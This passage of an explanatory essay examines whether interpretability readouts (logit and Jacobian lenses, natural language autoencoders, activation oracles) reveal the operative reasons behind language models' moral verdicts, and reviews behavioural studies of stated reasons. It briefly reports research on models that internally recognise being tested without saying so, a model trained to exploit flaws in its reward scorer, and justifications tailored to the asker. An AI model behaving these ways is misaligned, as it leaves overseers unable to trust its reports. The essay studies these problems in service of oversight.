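# Do text readouts of a language model's activations recover the reasons behind its ethical judgements?

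## The question, and what has to be kept apart

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. To compute these probabilities, it produces long vectors of numbers called activations. Activations contain a lot of information, but people can't interpret the raw numbers, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Several methods now turn an activation into a text readout, which is a list of words or a few sentences meant to describe what the activation encodes. Moral questions are an obvious place to try these methods, because a model that gives a moral opinion usually gives reasons too, and those reasons may or may not have influenced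 the opinion.

Suppose a user asks a model whether stealing medicine for a dying child is justified. The model replies that it is, because a child's life outweighs a shop's property and the family has no time to raise the money. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) open *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* with a similar prompt. They ask whether a model is more likely to continue "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong".

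The model's "yes" is its verdict. The child's life, the shop's property and the lack of time are considerations, which are features of a case that count for or against an action. They are also the model's stated reasons, because they appear in its reply. A text readout might show that the activations encoded the child's life while the model was producing its answer. Showing that the child's life produced the "yes" is much harder, and a readout that accurately reports what the activations encoded may still fail to do so.

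### How a prompt becomes a verdict

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. A token's place in the sequence is its position. The model turns every token into a vector and sends the vectors up through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the vector at a position in two ways, as Liga and colleagues explain: attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block does further work on the vector where it stands. In most current models each layer adds its contributions to what was already there. If $h_t^{(l)}$ is the activation at position $t$ after layer $l$, then

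$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}$$

where $a$ comes from the attention heads and $m$ from the feed-forward block.

Attention heads use information only from the current and earlier tokens, so what an activation can reflect depends on its position. In the unfinished sentence, the activation at "medicine" can reflect the theft but not the dying child, who appears later in the prompt. The activation at "morally", the last token, can reflect the whole sentence. Each token also has a separate activation at every layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model by present standards, has 32 layers, so a ten-token prompt produces 320 activations of 4,096 numbers each.

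At the top of the stack the model compares the activation at the last position with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. The better the match, the more probable the token. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the model's preference for "justified" over "wrong" is

$$(u_{\text{justified}} - u_{\text{wrong}}) \cdot h_T^{(L)}$$

with $u$ for the stored vectors, $T$ for the last position and $L$ for the last layer. At this point a single direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions settles the choice between the two words. The activation may also encode that the sentence is formal English, or that the medicine belonged to somebody, and if that information lies at right angles to the deciding direction it does not tip the choice. Lower in the stack things are less tidy, because later layers can turn any part of an activation into movement along the deciding direction.

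A full reply takes many such passes, one for each token. If the model writes "yes" first and its reasons afterwards, the attention heads can use the activations that led to the "yes", so the explanation may draw on whatever produced the verdict, but it doesn't have to. The model was trained to produce likely text and, later, replies that people rated well. A sentence about the value of a child's life is a likely continuation of "yes, because", and one that people would rate well, whatever computation came before. If the model writes its reasons first, it computes the verdict from text that includes them, so they are more likely to have influenced it. Even then, information from the prompt can reach the last position through the attention heads without passing through the written reasons.

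### Four lists of considerations

This leaves four lists that one could draw up for the same reply.

| List | In the medicine case | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Considerations in the prompt | A theft; a dying child | The question |
| Stated reasons | The child's life; the shop's property; no time to raise the money | The written reply |
| Encoded considerations | Unknown until someone examines the activations | The activations |
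| Operative reasons: considerations whose internal representation changed the verdict | Unknown until someone alters those representations | The verdict, before and after the alteration |

Any two of these can differ. In the invented reply, for example, the stated reasons refer to a family short of time, though the prompt mentions no family.

Activations can also encode something that nobody wrote. The medicine question gives no names or place and reads like an exam item, and a model might well represent it as one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the term "unverbalized evaluation awareness" for cases in which a model internally represents that something may be a test but doesn't mention this in its output. That representation is not a consideration for or against theft, so a readout may return plenty of material that belongs on none of the four lists.

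A prompt can also contain a weighty consideration that has no effect on the model's answer. Liga and colleagues point out that their sentence concerns a moral matter, asks for a judgment of someone's conduct (as a question about manners or prudence also would), and contains the word "morally". A component inside the model that affects the answer could be responding to any of these properties. If the answer depends only on that word, the dying child in the prompt plays no part in the verdict.

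The clearest example of a gap between what a model encodes and what it states comes from outside ethics. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, an introduction to one of the readout methods, uses the question of how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The natural way to reach "eight" is to identify the animal as a spider first, and a model can write "eight" without writing "spider". It may instead have memorised the association between webs and eight legs, in which case there is no hidden "spider" step to find. In the medicine case, a model might similarly use the pharmacist's loss of money as an intermediate step without stating it.

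People's stated reasons can also differ from their operative reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but she is moved by the benefit to her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she defends the tax by talking about child obesity, everything she says may be true, but it is still not why she acted. The review of earlier work in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes something similar in language models, called "moral mimicry", in which the model adapts its justification to the perceived identity of the person asking. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the medicine question both for someone who sounds like a nurse and for someone who sounds like a shop owner, but talks of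 care to the first and of compensation to the second. The operative reasons may have changed with the asker, but since the child and the theft are the same in both cases, it is more natural to suspect that only the wording did.

The distinction between encoded considerations and operative reasons is the most relevant one for text readouts, and the easiest to miss. A model must represent that the child is dying just to write sensibly about the child. That representation could be strong and easy to read even if the verdict would be exactly the same without it. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), an observational study of a single open model, acknowledges that a high rank for ethics-labelled activity does not by itself show causal weight. It adds that a low rank does not rule out moral reasoning, since many components with no ethical label could carry it out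 together. *Decoded but Unused* (2026) raises a related problem about verdicts that shift when someone rewords the case. The new words might act only at the last layer, as a push towards one answer, in which case we would learn little from the shift about how the model represents the act itself.

Philosophers distinguish normative reasons from motivating reasons. A normative reason is, in T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in some way. A motivating reason is one for which somebody actually acts. Operative reasons are the nearest thing in a language model to motivating reasons, but calling a reason operative is a purely causal claim that leaves open whether the model has motives.

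In the same literature, reasons also have weight, which a list of considerations leaves out. That a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. Whether one ought to tell it depends on which reason outweighs the other. Two models could both list the child's life and the shop's property but reach opposite verdicts, and a readout that recovered every item on the list would not explain why. A consideration that does not reverse the verdict can still be operative to the extent that it changes the verdict's strength. For example, the shop's property might weaken the model's preference for "justified" without reversing it.

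### Why ethics has no answer key

A researcher knows the right answer to an arithmetic problem or the spider question, and has a good idea of the step that leads to it. They can therefore check whether a readout returns that step, such as "spider", but they can't check a readout this way in the medicine case.

More than one verdict can be defensible. In *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of 69 papers on the moral competence of language models, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that moral ground truth is unattainable outside extreme cases, because reasonable people can disagree on most moral problems of any complexity. Polling a crowd does not solve this, because different ways of combining judgments give different results, there is no neutral way to choose among them, and the combined judgments may well contradict one another. Even so, 52 of the 69 papers score models against some reference standard.

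Even if everyone agreed on the verdict, they could have different reasons for it. One person might think the theft is justified because life ranks above property, another because parents have special duties to their children, and a third because the price of the medicine was extortionate. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg built a theory of moral development on a similar case, in which a man called Heinz steals a drug for his dying wife. Kohlberg was interested in the form of the justification, and each of his six stages includes arguments both for and against the theft. So a verdict of "justified" reveals very little about the reasoning behind it. There is a fact about which considerations influenced a given model's verdict, but nobody can write it down in advance and check a readout against it.

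There may be a partial key made up of irrelevant considerations, which are easier to agree on than the correct list of relevant ones. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, observes that a lie to one's spouse is usually acceptable if it is part of a surprise party, but that deceit is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday (UAB Reporter, 2026). A verdict on the medicine that depended on the day of the week would be defective on any moral view worth considering.

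The other difficulty is that models can easily produce moral language, because they have read an enormous amount of moral argument, including the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini, May and others (*Nature*, 2026) call one result the facsimile problem: a model may imitate moral reasoning without the understanding that ought to lie behind it. The test questions make imitation easier still. Snoswell and colleagues complain that nearly all of them already pick out the morally relevant features, which they liken to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the remaining 1%. The medicine question has the same flaw. It consists almost entirely of a theft and a dying child, so a readout containing "life", "theft" and "child" proves little, because anyone could have written that list from the prompt alone.

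### Acting well for the reasons given

May and his co-authors give a reason to care what went on inside the model even if the medicine verdict is defensible and the stated reasons are decent. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Before anyone lets a model help decide who receives an organ transplant, they want evidence of competence, because they think it is likely to be the best evidence that good performance will hold up at scale. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes sound moral reasoning from the ability to predict what verdict people would give.

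The usual example is Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices because honesty is good for trade, and who would cheat his customers if cheating became more profitable. Similarly, a model whose "yes" depends on the word "morally", or on who seems to be asking, may change its verdict when either changes, while still writing about the value of a child's life. Its stated reasons would then be a poor guide to what it will do next, and predicting behaviour is a large part of what reasons are for. Snoswell and colleagues say that a justification has value only insofar as it expresses considerations that the agent would treat as equally binding in similar cases.

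Moral philosophers have debated the same requirement in asking when someone deserves credit for an action. Nomy Arpaly holds that someone deserves praise for doing the right thing only if she did it for the reasons that make it right. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Markovits 2010) defends a similar view, on which an action has moral worth when the agent's motivating reasons coincide with the reasons that justify it. Fearnley thinks that coincidence in the actual case is not enough, and argues for a further, counterfactual condition about what would have happened in different circumstances. The structure of these views carries over to language models, whether or not a model could ever deserve such credit. Fearnley's condition is close to what an experimenter would test in practice by altering something and checking whether the verdict follows the reason.

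Markovits also observes that we can ask what else must be true of a right action for it to have moral worth without first settling what makes actions right. Similarly, people who disagree about the theft can still investigate whether a model's stated reasons are its operative reasons. This makes the missing answer key less of a problem, but it doesn't supply a list of the operative reasons. Researchers have been slow to investigate this question. Of the 69 papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, whose searches ran to July 2025, 33 asked models to justify their verdicts, but none investigated whether the verdicts rested on those justifications.

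## How an activation is turned into text

Text readouts differ mainly in how they turn an activation into words. A lens multiplies the activation by a matrix and lists the words that score highest. Other methods pass the activation to a second language model, which writes sentences about it and may add details that don't come from the activation.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens takes an activation $h$ from a lower layer and compares it with the stored vectors for the vocabulary, as if it had already reached the top:

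$$\text{logit lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(h))$$

The output embedding, $W_U$, is the matrix whose rows are the stored vectors. The function norm rescales its input, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. None of this requires training. In the medicine case, one could take the activation at "morally" after the 20th of Llama's 32 layers and read off the twenty words with the highest scores.

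The logit lens works well in late layers, because each layer adds to the output of the one before and a late activation resembles the final one. In earlier layers, a model may store a concept in a direction that later layers rewrite, so comparing the activation with the stored vectors gives meaningless results. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) tested the logit lens on a prompt with the answer "red" and the unwritten intermediate step "Mars". Both words appeared in the later layers, but before about 58% of the model's depth the lens returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

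Gurnee and most of the other researchers behind these readouts work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the rewriting. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. In this case it records how much each number in a last-layer activation changes when someone slightly changes each number in an activation at layer $l$. For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, that makes a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096. The sensitivities vary from one text to another, so Gurnee and colleagues average them:

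$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

The average runs over a thousand passages of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's training data. Within each passage it runs over every position $t$ and every position $t'$ from there onwards, so it includes effects on words the model will write later as well as on the next one. The result is one matrix per layer, which anyone can reuse on any prompt:

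$$\text{J-lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_l h_l))$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_l$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the activation as it is.

A toy example shows how the logit lens and the J-lens differ. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the stored vectors are (1, 0) for "child" and (0, 1) for "theft". For an activation $h$ of (0.2, 1), the logit lens ranks "theft" first. If the later layers, on average, swap the two numbers, then $J_l h$ is (1, 0.2) and the J-lens ranks "child" first, which is the word this activation usually leads the model to output.

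"Usually" matters here. Gurnee and colleagues average because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with the particular use it makes of the concept in that prompt. They want only the disposition. For moral verdicts, however, the particular use is what makes a consideration operative. If someone adds a small vector $\delta$ to an activation in the medicine case, the model's preference for "justified" over "wrong" changes by roughly

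$$(u_{\text{justified}} - u_{\text{wrong}}) \cdot J^{\text{prompt}} \delta$$

where $J^{\text{prompt}}$ is the Jacobian for that prompt and position. (This again leaves the rescaling aside.) The averaged matrix can't supply this number. A high rank for "child" means that the activation tends to make models say "child" across many texts, and it leaves open whether the child is pushing this verdict in either direction.

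An older method, the tuned lens, also applies a linear map at each layer, but researchers train that map to match the model's final output. In the Mars example, it returned "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards, displacing the intermediate step. Applied to the medicine sentence, the tuned lens would probably return the verdict at most layers and little else. The J-lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which Gurnee and colleagues consider an advantage. They compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept, including arithmetic, rhymes, misspellings and two-step factual questions, but none about morality. The J-lens recovered the concept most reliably on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them.

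### What a ranked list of words can express

A J-lens list can contain assessments that appear nowhere in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who said their pain was gone after taking Tylenol. When the dose was 1,000 mg, the top words partway through the message, before the model had started its reply, included "safe" and "maximum". When it was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, they included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". A version of the model from before its training as an assistant gave "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. A word like "unsafe" is close to what one would hope to find in a moral case.

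The vocabulary is a tighter constraint. The J-lens has one direction for each token, so a concept can appear directly in the readout only if it has a one-token name. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that the reader has to put together. Many moral considerations take a whole phrase to express. The idea that parents have special duties to their own children might show up as "parent", "duty" and "child" scattered through a list, or might not be recognisable at all.

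A list also leaves out how its words relate. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a readout contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" but doesn't show how the model has connected them. This is a worse problem in ethics, where two models with the same list of considerations can reach opposite verdicts. The list doesn't show whether each consideration counts in favour or against. Its scores measure how strongly an activation favours a word, which is different from the weight of a reason.

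Some lists make no sense to a human reader. Nearly all the lists from roughly the first third of the layers are noise, and in the last few layers the lists become predictions of the next token. A researcher can ignore the ranking and follow one word, such as "child", across layers and positions, but has to decide beforehand what to look for.

Gurnee and colleagues tried two ways around the vocabulary limit. For the "template lens", they had Claude write passages leading up to each of about 12,700 common words, then built a direction for each word from the model's average activation just before it. This handles "blackmail" but, like the tuned lens, sometimes skips to the answer. Their "oracle lens" trains a model to propose short phrases whose directions add up to approximately the activation. On the overdose message, it produced a phrase about the dosage being toxic and dangerous. These phrases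 are easier to read than lists, but the method requires training two extra models, so it loses much of the simplicity of a lens.

### The claim that these words form a workspace

Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models contain something that plays a role similar to the global workspace proposed in neuroscience, and that the J-lens approximately picks it out. The paper's title makes this claim, which goes much further than saying that the J-lens is a useful readout. Global workspace theory holds that most of the brain's processing happens in separate specialised systems, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared store that many of these systems can read. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

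The J-space is the set of activations that can be built by adding together a small number of J-lens directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The number is limited because each token has its own direction and there are more tokens than dimensions, so all the directions together could build practically any activation. In layers from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, a typical activation has around 25 of these directions meaningfully active. Together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, a measure of how much the activations differ from one another. The rest appears to consist largely of grammar and bookkeeping.

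Experiments suggest that this small part of a concept's representation affects the model's answers more than the rest does. The researchers took the model's representation of a concept, such as a particular sport, and separated the portion inside the J-space, which held about 6 to 7% of the variance, from the portion outside it. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it, and swapped in the representation of a different item. The new item appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the inside portion, and in 5% when they swapped the outside portion, scaled to the same size. On factual questions with an unwritten intermediate step, swapping the inside portion changed the final answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside portion.

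The J-lens selects directions by their effect on words, so their link to speech is partly built into the method. The results on unwritten steps are stronger evidence, because when the researchers changed one concept, the answer changed to a different word. But Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, and the researchers describe the lens as an approximate and incomplete picture of the workspace.

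Some tasks bypass the J-space, and this is the most useful part of the claim for moral verdicts. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Although "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks, it affected the answer only in the first. The test used just eight passages, but the difference between the tasks was nearly complete.

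The researchers say they can't predict whether a given task will use the J-space, so it is unclear whether moral verdicts do. When they removed the strongest J-space content across many layers, the model's accuracy on two-step factual questions fell almost to zero, but its ability to classify the sentiment of a text hardly changed. Giving a one-word answer to a familiar dilemma may be more like classifying sentiment than answering a two-step question. If so, the words in the lens would describe the case but contribute little to the verdict.

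### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in sentences. There are no known correct descriptions to train it on, because nobody knows what an activation encodes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that a description instead counts as good if another model can use it to rebuild the activation. An NLA therefore has two parts, a verbalizer that turns the activation into text and a reconstructor that turns the text back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study.

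Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the verbalizer a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector and a placeholder token where the vector belongs. A model usually begins by looking up an input vector for each token. The researchers replace the placeholder's input vector with the activation, scaled to a standard length. The verbalizer then generates four or five short passages as usual, one token at a time. It receives neither the original text nor the activations at other positions.

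The reconstructor keeps only the first $l$ layers of the model, where $l$ is the layer the activation came from. It reads the description and produces an activation at its last token. A learned linear map, plus a constant, turns this into the rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$. The error is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version, averaged over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2\right]$$

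The reconstructor outputs a vector, so ordinary training can use this error directly to bring that vector closer to the original. The verbalizer outputs words, and ordinary training can't pass the error back smoothly through a choice between words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore train it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and receives a score for each. In the NLAs they trained for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each, and training makes the descriptions that led to smaller errors more likely.

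The verbalizer and reconstructor start as copies of the original model, and they do badly at first. The verbalizer writes nonsense because it has not been trained to take a mid-layer activation in place of an input token. The researchers therefore gave both models a warm start before the reinforcement learning. They cut passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise what a language model would represent internally at each cut. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

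Claude never saw the activations, so its summaries are informed guesses. The request asked for the four or five features most important for predicting the next words, and suggested looking at grammar, genre, style and the direction of an argument, among other things. The researchers acknowledge that this request "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. In the medicine case, one likely bias is that the summary spends space on the fact that the sentence is unfinished and needs an adjective, which leaves less for the dying child.

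The squared error doesn't measure whether the text is readable or true. The two halves could in principle develop a code that only they understand, and in some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The warm start gives the verbalizer a readable style at the outset. A further penalty, based on a measure called KL divergence, discourages the verbalizer's word probabilities from moving too far from those of a reference model, normally the model before reinforcement learning.

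The resulting descriptions can express more than a word list. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who sees a carrot and has to grab it. The description at the end of that line mentioned playful verse, a joke format and, repeatedly, a rabbit, which the model then used as its rhyme. A description could in principle state that a child's life outweighs a shop's property, which a list of separate words cannot do. But it could also state this when the activation doesn't encode it, and NLA descriptions do contain false claims.

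The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so reading every position becomes impractical beyond around ten thousand tokens of text. Someone studying a long moral argument has to choose which positions to read.

### Fraction of variance explained

Researchers usually report an NLA's accuracy as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

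Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation, and the denominator is the error from guessing that average every time. A reconstructor with the same error scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

Take two activations of two numbers each, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from it, so the bottom of the fraction is 0.5. Suppose the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.2) for the first and (0.4, 0.8) for the second. The squared errors are

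$$0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.4^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.20$$

with an average of 0.14. The FVE is 1 − 0.14/0.5 = 0.72. The first reconstruction is considerably better than the second, which the overall figure does not show.

The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated on three Claude models had an FVE of around 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and later reached between 0.6 and 0.8. FVE is based on distance in a space with thousands of dimensions, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of a description's sentences are true or that it covers 70% of the considerations.

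FVE also weights every direction by how much the activations vary along it, whatever that direction does. Suppose the direction that separates "justified" from "wrong" carries 1% of the variance. A reconstruction that lost only that direction would have an FVE of 0.99 but would no longer contain the verdict. The J-space figures suggest that this is a real concern. If the words that a model can report and reason with account for at most 10% of the variance, an NLA with an FVE of 0.7 could miss all of them, since it leaves 30% unexplained. The 10% and the 0.7 come from different models and somewhat different calculations, so the comparison is rough, but a good FVE can't guarantee that a description includes what matters for an answer.

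The choice of layer also affects what the text includes. The main Claude NLAs read activations two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an online demonstration, uses a similar depth, reading layer 53 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and layer 41 of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that reading this late can miss a general idea. They studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers. Descriptions from an NLA just below the midpoint mentioned those flaws as a general phenomenon. Descriptions from NLAs at two-thirds often mentioned the model's specific habits, but not the idea behind them. Similarly, a description of a later layer could leave out a moral principle and mention only its application to the case.

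### Activation oracles

A researcher can ask an activation oracle about a particular consideration. The oracle is also a language model that takes activations as input, but it receives a question with them, such as "What language is this text in?", and outputs an answer. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built on an earlier approach called LatentQA and trained oracles on a wider range of tasks.

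Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. To create these for the LatentQA data, researchers give a model an instruction, such as to talk about quantum mechanics, and record its activations in the conversation that follows. Because they know the instruction, they can write a question about the conversation and its correct answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists two further parts of the standard recipe: yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the words before or after a stretch of activations, which needs no human labels. The recipe does not require that the activation can be rebuilt from the oracle's answer, as it must be from an NLA description.

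Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on problems far from their training data. In one, a model had learned a game of hinting at a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified both the goal and the word, "tree". Training oracles on more kinds of task consistently improved their performance. These results are encouraging for the hidden-considerations problem, although a secret word is much more specific than a moral reason, and the experimenters knew the word.

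The question put to an oracle carries information of its own, which can shape the answer. If someone asks whether the model approved of the theft because the child was dying, the question already contains a theft, a dying child and a plausible explanation. A language model could answer "yes" while ignoring the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give this as a reason to put more weight on unprompted descriptions. In tests of oracles they had trained themselves, simple rewordings moved scores by up to 10% in either direction. One of their examples compares the open question "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" Someone studying moral reasons would want to ask questions like the second. Their oracles were trained on a single narrow set of questions, so better training might reduce the effect.

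An oracle can also use the activation and still tell us little about the model's reasons. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes a "text-inversion" problem, in which an oracle works out from the activation roughly what the surrounding text was, then answers from that text. Its answer could be the same as if it had detected the model's reasons. In the medicine case, it could recover the prompt and then give its own opinion of why somebody might approve of the theft. The paper suggests feeding in activations from several layers and positions and using better conversational data, but predicts that a better unsupervised training task would bring the largest gains.

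Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, split the work between two models. The first reconstructs the original text from the activation without seeing any question, and the second answers questions using only that reconstruction. If an answer is wrong, readers can check whether the information was already missing from the reconstruction.

They compared the methods on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, using questions about the main idea and details of short texts, scored from 0 to 1. Activation oracles scored 0.42 and LatentQA 0.48. Their own method reached 0.61 after four rounds of training on a judge's preferences between reconstructions, although more than a quarter of the reconstructions had become highly repetitive. These scores measure how well a method recovers the text. That suits many purposes, but for a moral verdict even a perfect reconstruction would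 return only the prompt, not the reasons behind the verdict.

The table compares the methods. For activation oracles and text reconstruction, it lists the layers that gave Zhao and colleagues the best results when the model under study also did the decoding.

| Method | Input | Training signal | Output | Layers read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | One activation | None | Ranked single tokens | Any; mostly readable in later layers |
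| Jacobian lens | One activation | None; an average of sensitivities over about 1,000 passages | Ranked single tokens | Any; most informative from about 38% to 92% of depth |
| NLA | One activation | Claude's summaries first, then the error in rebuilding the activation | Four or five short passages | One chosen layer, usually two-thirds of the way up |
| Activation oracle | One or more activations and a question | Known answers to questions, classification labels and nearby text | An answer | Layer 27 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B; layer 19 in Mistral-Small-24B |
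| Text reconstruction with separate question answering | One activation; the question goes only to the second model | The original text, then preferences between reconstructions | Reconstructed text and an answer based on it | Layer 31 in Llama-3.1-8B; layer 39 in Mistral-Small-24B |

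## Behavioural evidence on the reasons models state

The obvious standard for judging a text readout on a moral question is the explanation the model itself writes, but this standard is useful only if the explanation has some connection with how the model reached its verdict. Several groups have looked for that connection by changing their questions and comparing the replies. They did not examine activations, so their evidence about the reasons that led to a verdict is indirect.

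### Reasons written before and after the answer

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave a range of models 640 versions of the trolley problem. In each, a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the model must choose which of two groups will live. The groups contained one to five people each and differed in age, gender, fitness or social status. For example, a model might choose between a boy and an elderly man, or between one doctor and five criminals. The models had to reason step by step before deciding in one condition, and decide first and then explain the decision in the other.

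Samway and colleagues sorted the reasons in these replies into two families. Consequentialist reasons concern an action's results, such as the number of lives it saves. Deontological reasons concern rules, rights and duties that hold whatever the results, such as a rule against choosing between people by gender. In the medicine case, a consequentialist would weigh a child's death against a small loss to the shop, while a deontologist might start from the owner's right to the medicine or a parent's duty to the child. The researchers found 16 recurring reasons in about 100 replies, assigned eight to each family, and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label the replies. Their score is the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones, so it ranges from −1 to +1.

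| | Reasoning first | Decision first |
|---|---|---|
| All dilemmas | +0.052 | +0.230 |
| Age | +0.364 | +0.576 |
| Fitness | +0.028 | +0.243 |
| Social status | −0.042 | +0.103 |
| Gender | −0.143 | −0.003 |
| How far the model favoured the larger group (0 to 1) | 0.792 | 0.641 |

Samway and colleagues found that models gave a larger share of consequentialist reasons after deciding than before, in all four kinds of dilemma. The reasoning written before the decision was close to even, with an average score of +0.052, which corresponds to about 53% consequentialist reasons and 47% deontological ones. It leaned deontological only on gender and social status. Explanations written after the decision were about 61% consequentialist. These averages support a weaker claim than the researchers' own summary, which describes deontological reasoning before the answer and consequentialist explanations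 after it.

Models that reasoned first also made more consequentialist choices, favouring the larger group more, even though they gave fewer consequentialist reasons. The table's two sets of explanations therefore accompany different sets of decisions. The labelling adds some uncertainty. Gemini agreed well with human labels, but the researchers checked this only on replies from two models that had reasoned first, and it might label explanations written after the decision differently. Some reasons could also belong to either family. "Save the vulnerable" counts as deontological in this scheme, though someone might save a child because the child has the most to lose.

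The researchers suggest that reasoning written before the choice gives a more faithful picture of how models decide, because the reasons in it correlated more strongly with how often models saved the larger group. They acknowledge that they can't establish causality. The correlations are also limited because they run across models. Models that often mention the number of lives tend to save more lives, but one of these models could mention the number out of habit in every reply, including those where it made no difference. Egalitarian reasons, which the scheme counts as deontological, also had a strong positive correlation with saving the larger group, so a reason's category is a poor guide to the choice it accompanies.

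There is better evidence that the order affects the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models could blame the writer, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict rather than after changed 22.8% of the verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system message, a separate field for standing instructions, changed 22.5%. When the researchers repeated a question without changing it, the models gave a different verdict about 8% of the time.

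Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that such choices of procedure matter more than anything else they varied, including the wording of the story. The comparison is not quite fair, because they picked the 100 posts so that each of four verdicts was equally common. In the full collection, 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other party, and that verdict was by far the most stable. The 100 posts therefore include an unusual number of cases where the verdict changes easily. The order almost certainly matters, though, and anyone who scores a readout has to decide which order to use.

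Asking for reasons before the verdict and asking for them after it both have drawbacks. Reasons written first are more likely to be the ones that produced the verdict, but an activation at the verdict can then encode "child" and "property" simply because the model has just written those words. A readout at that position could match the stated reasons perfectly even if they had no effect. If the model gives its verdict first, a match can't come from copying, because the explanation doesn't exist yet when the researcher records the activation. However, that explanation is less likely to reflect what produced the verdict.

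A reasonable compromise is to take the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything, and to report matches with the two kinds of text separately. Each readout should be compared with the text from its own run, since verdicts can differ between runs.

Models trained to deliberate at length before replying produce another text that a readout could be compared with. Samway and colleagues paired six of these models with their closest ordinary counterparts, and in five pairs the deliberation was more consequentialist than the ordinary model's step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders often can't get the deliberation of closed models. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *MoReBench*, a benchmark of moral reasoning, that companies tend to release a generated summary instead. Scoring a readout against that summary would mean comparing two paraphrases.

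### When a small change moves the verdict

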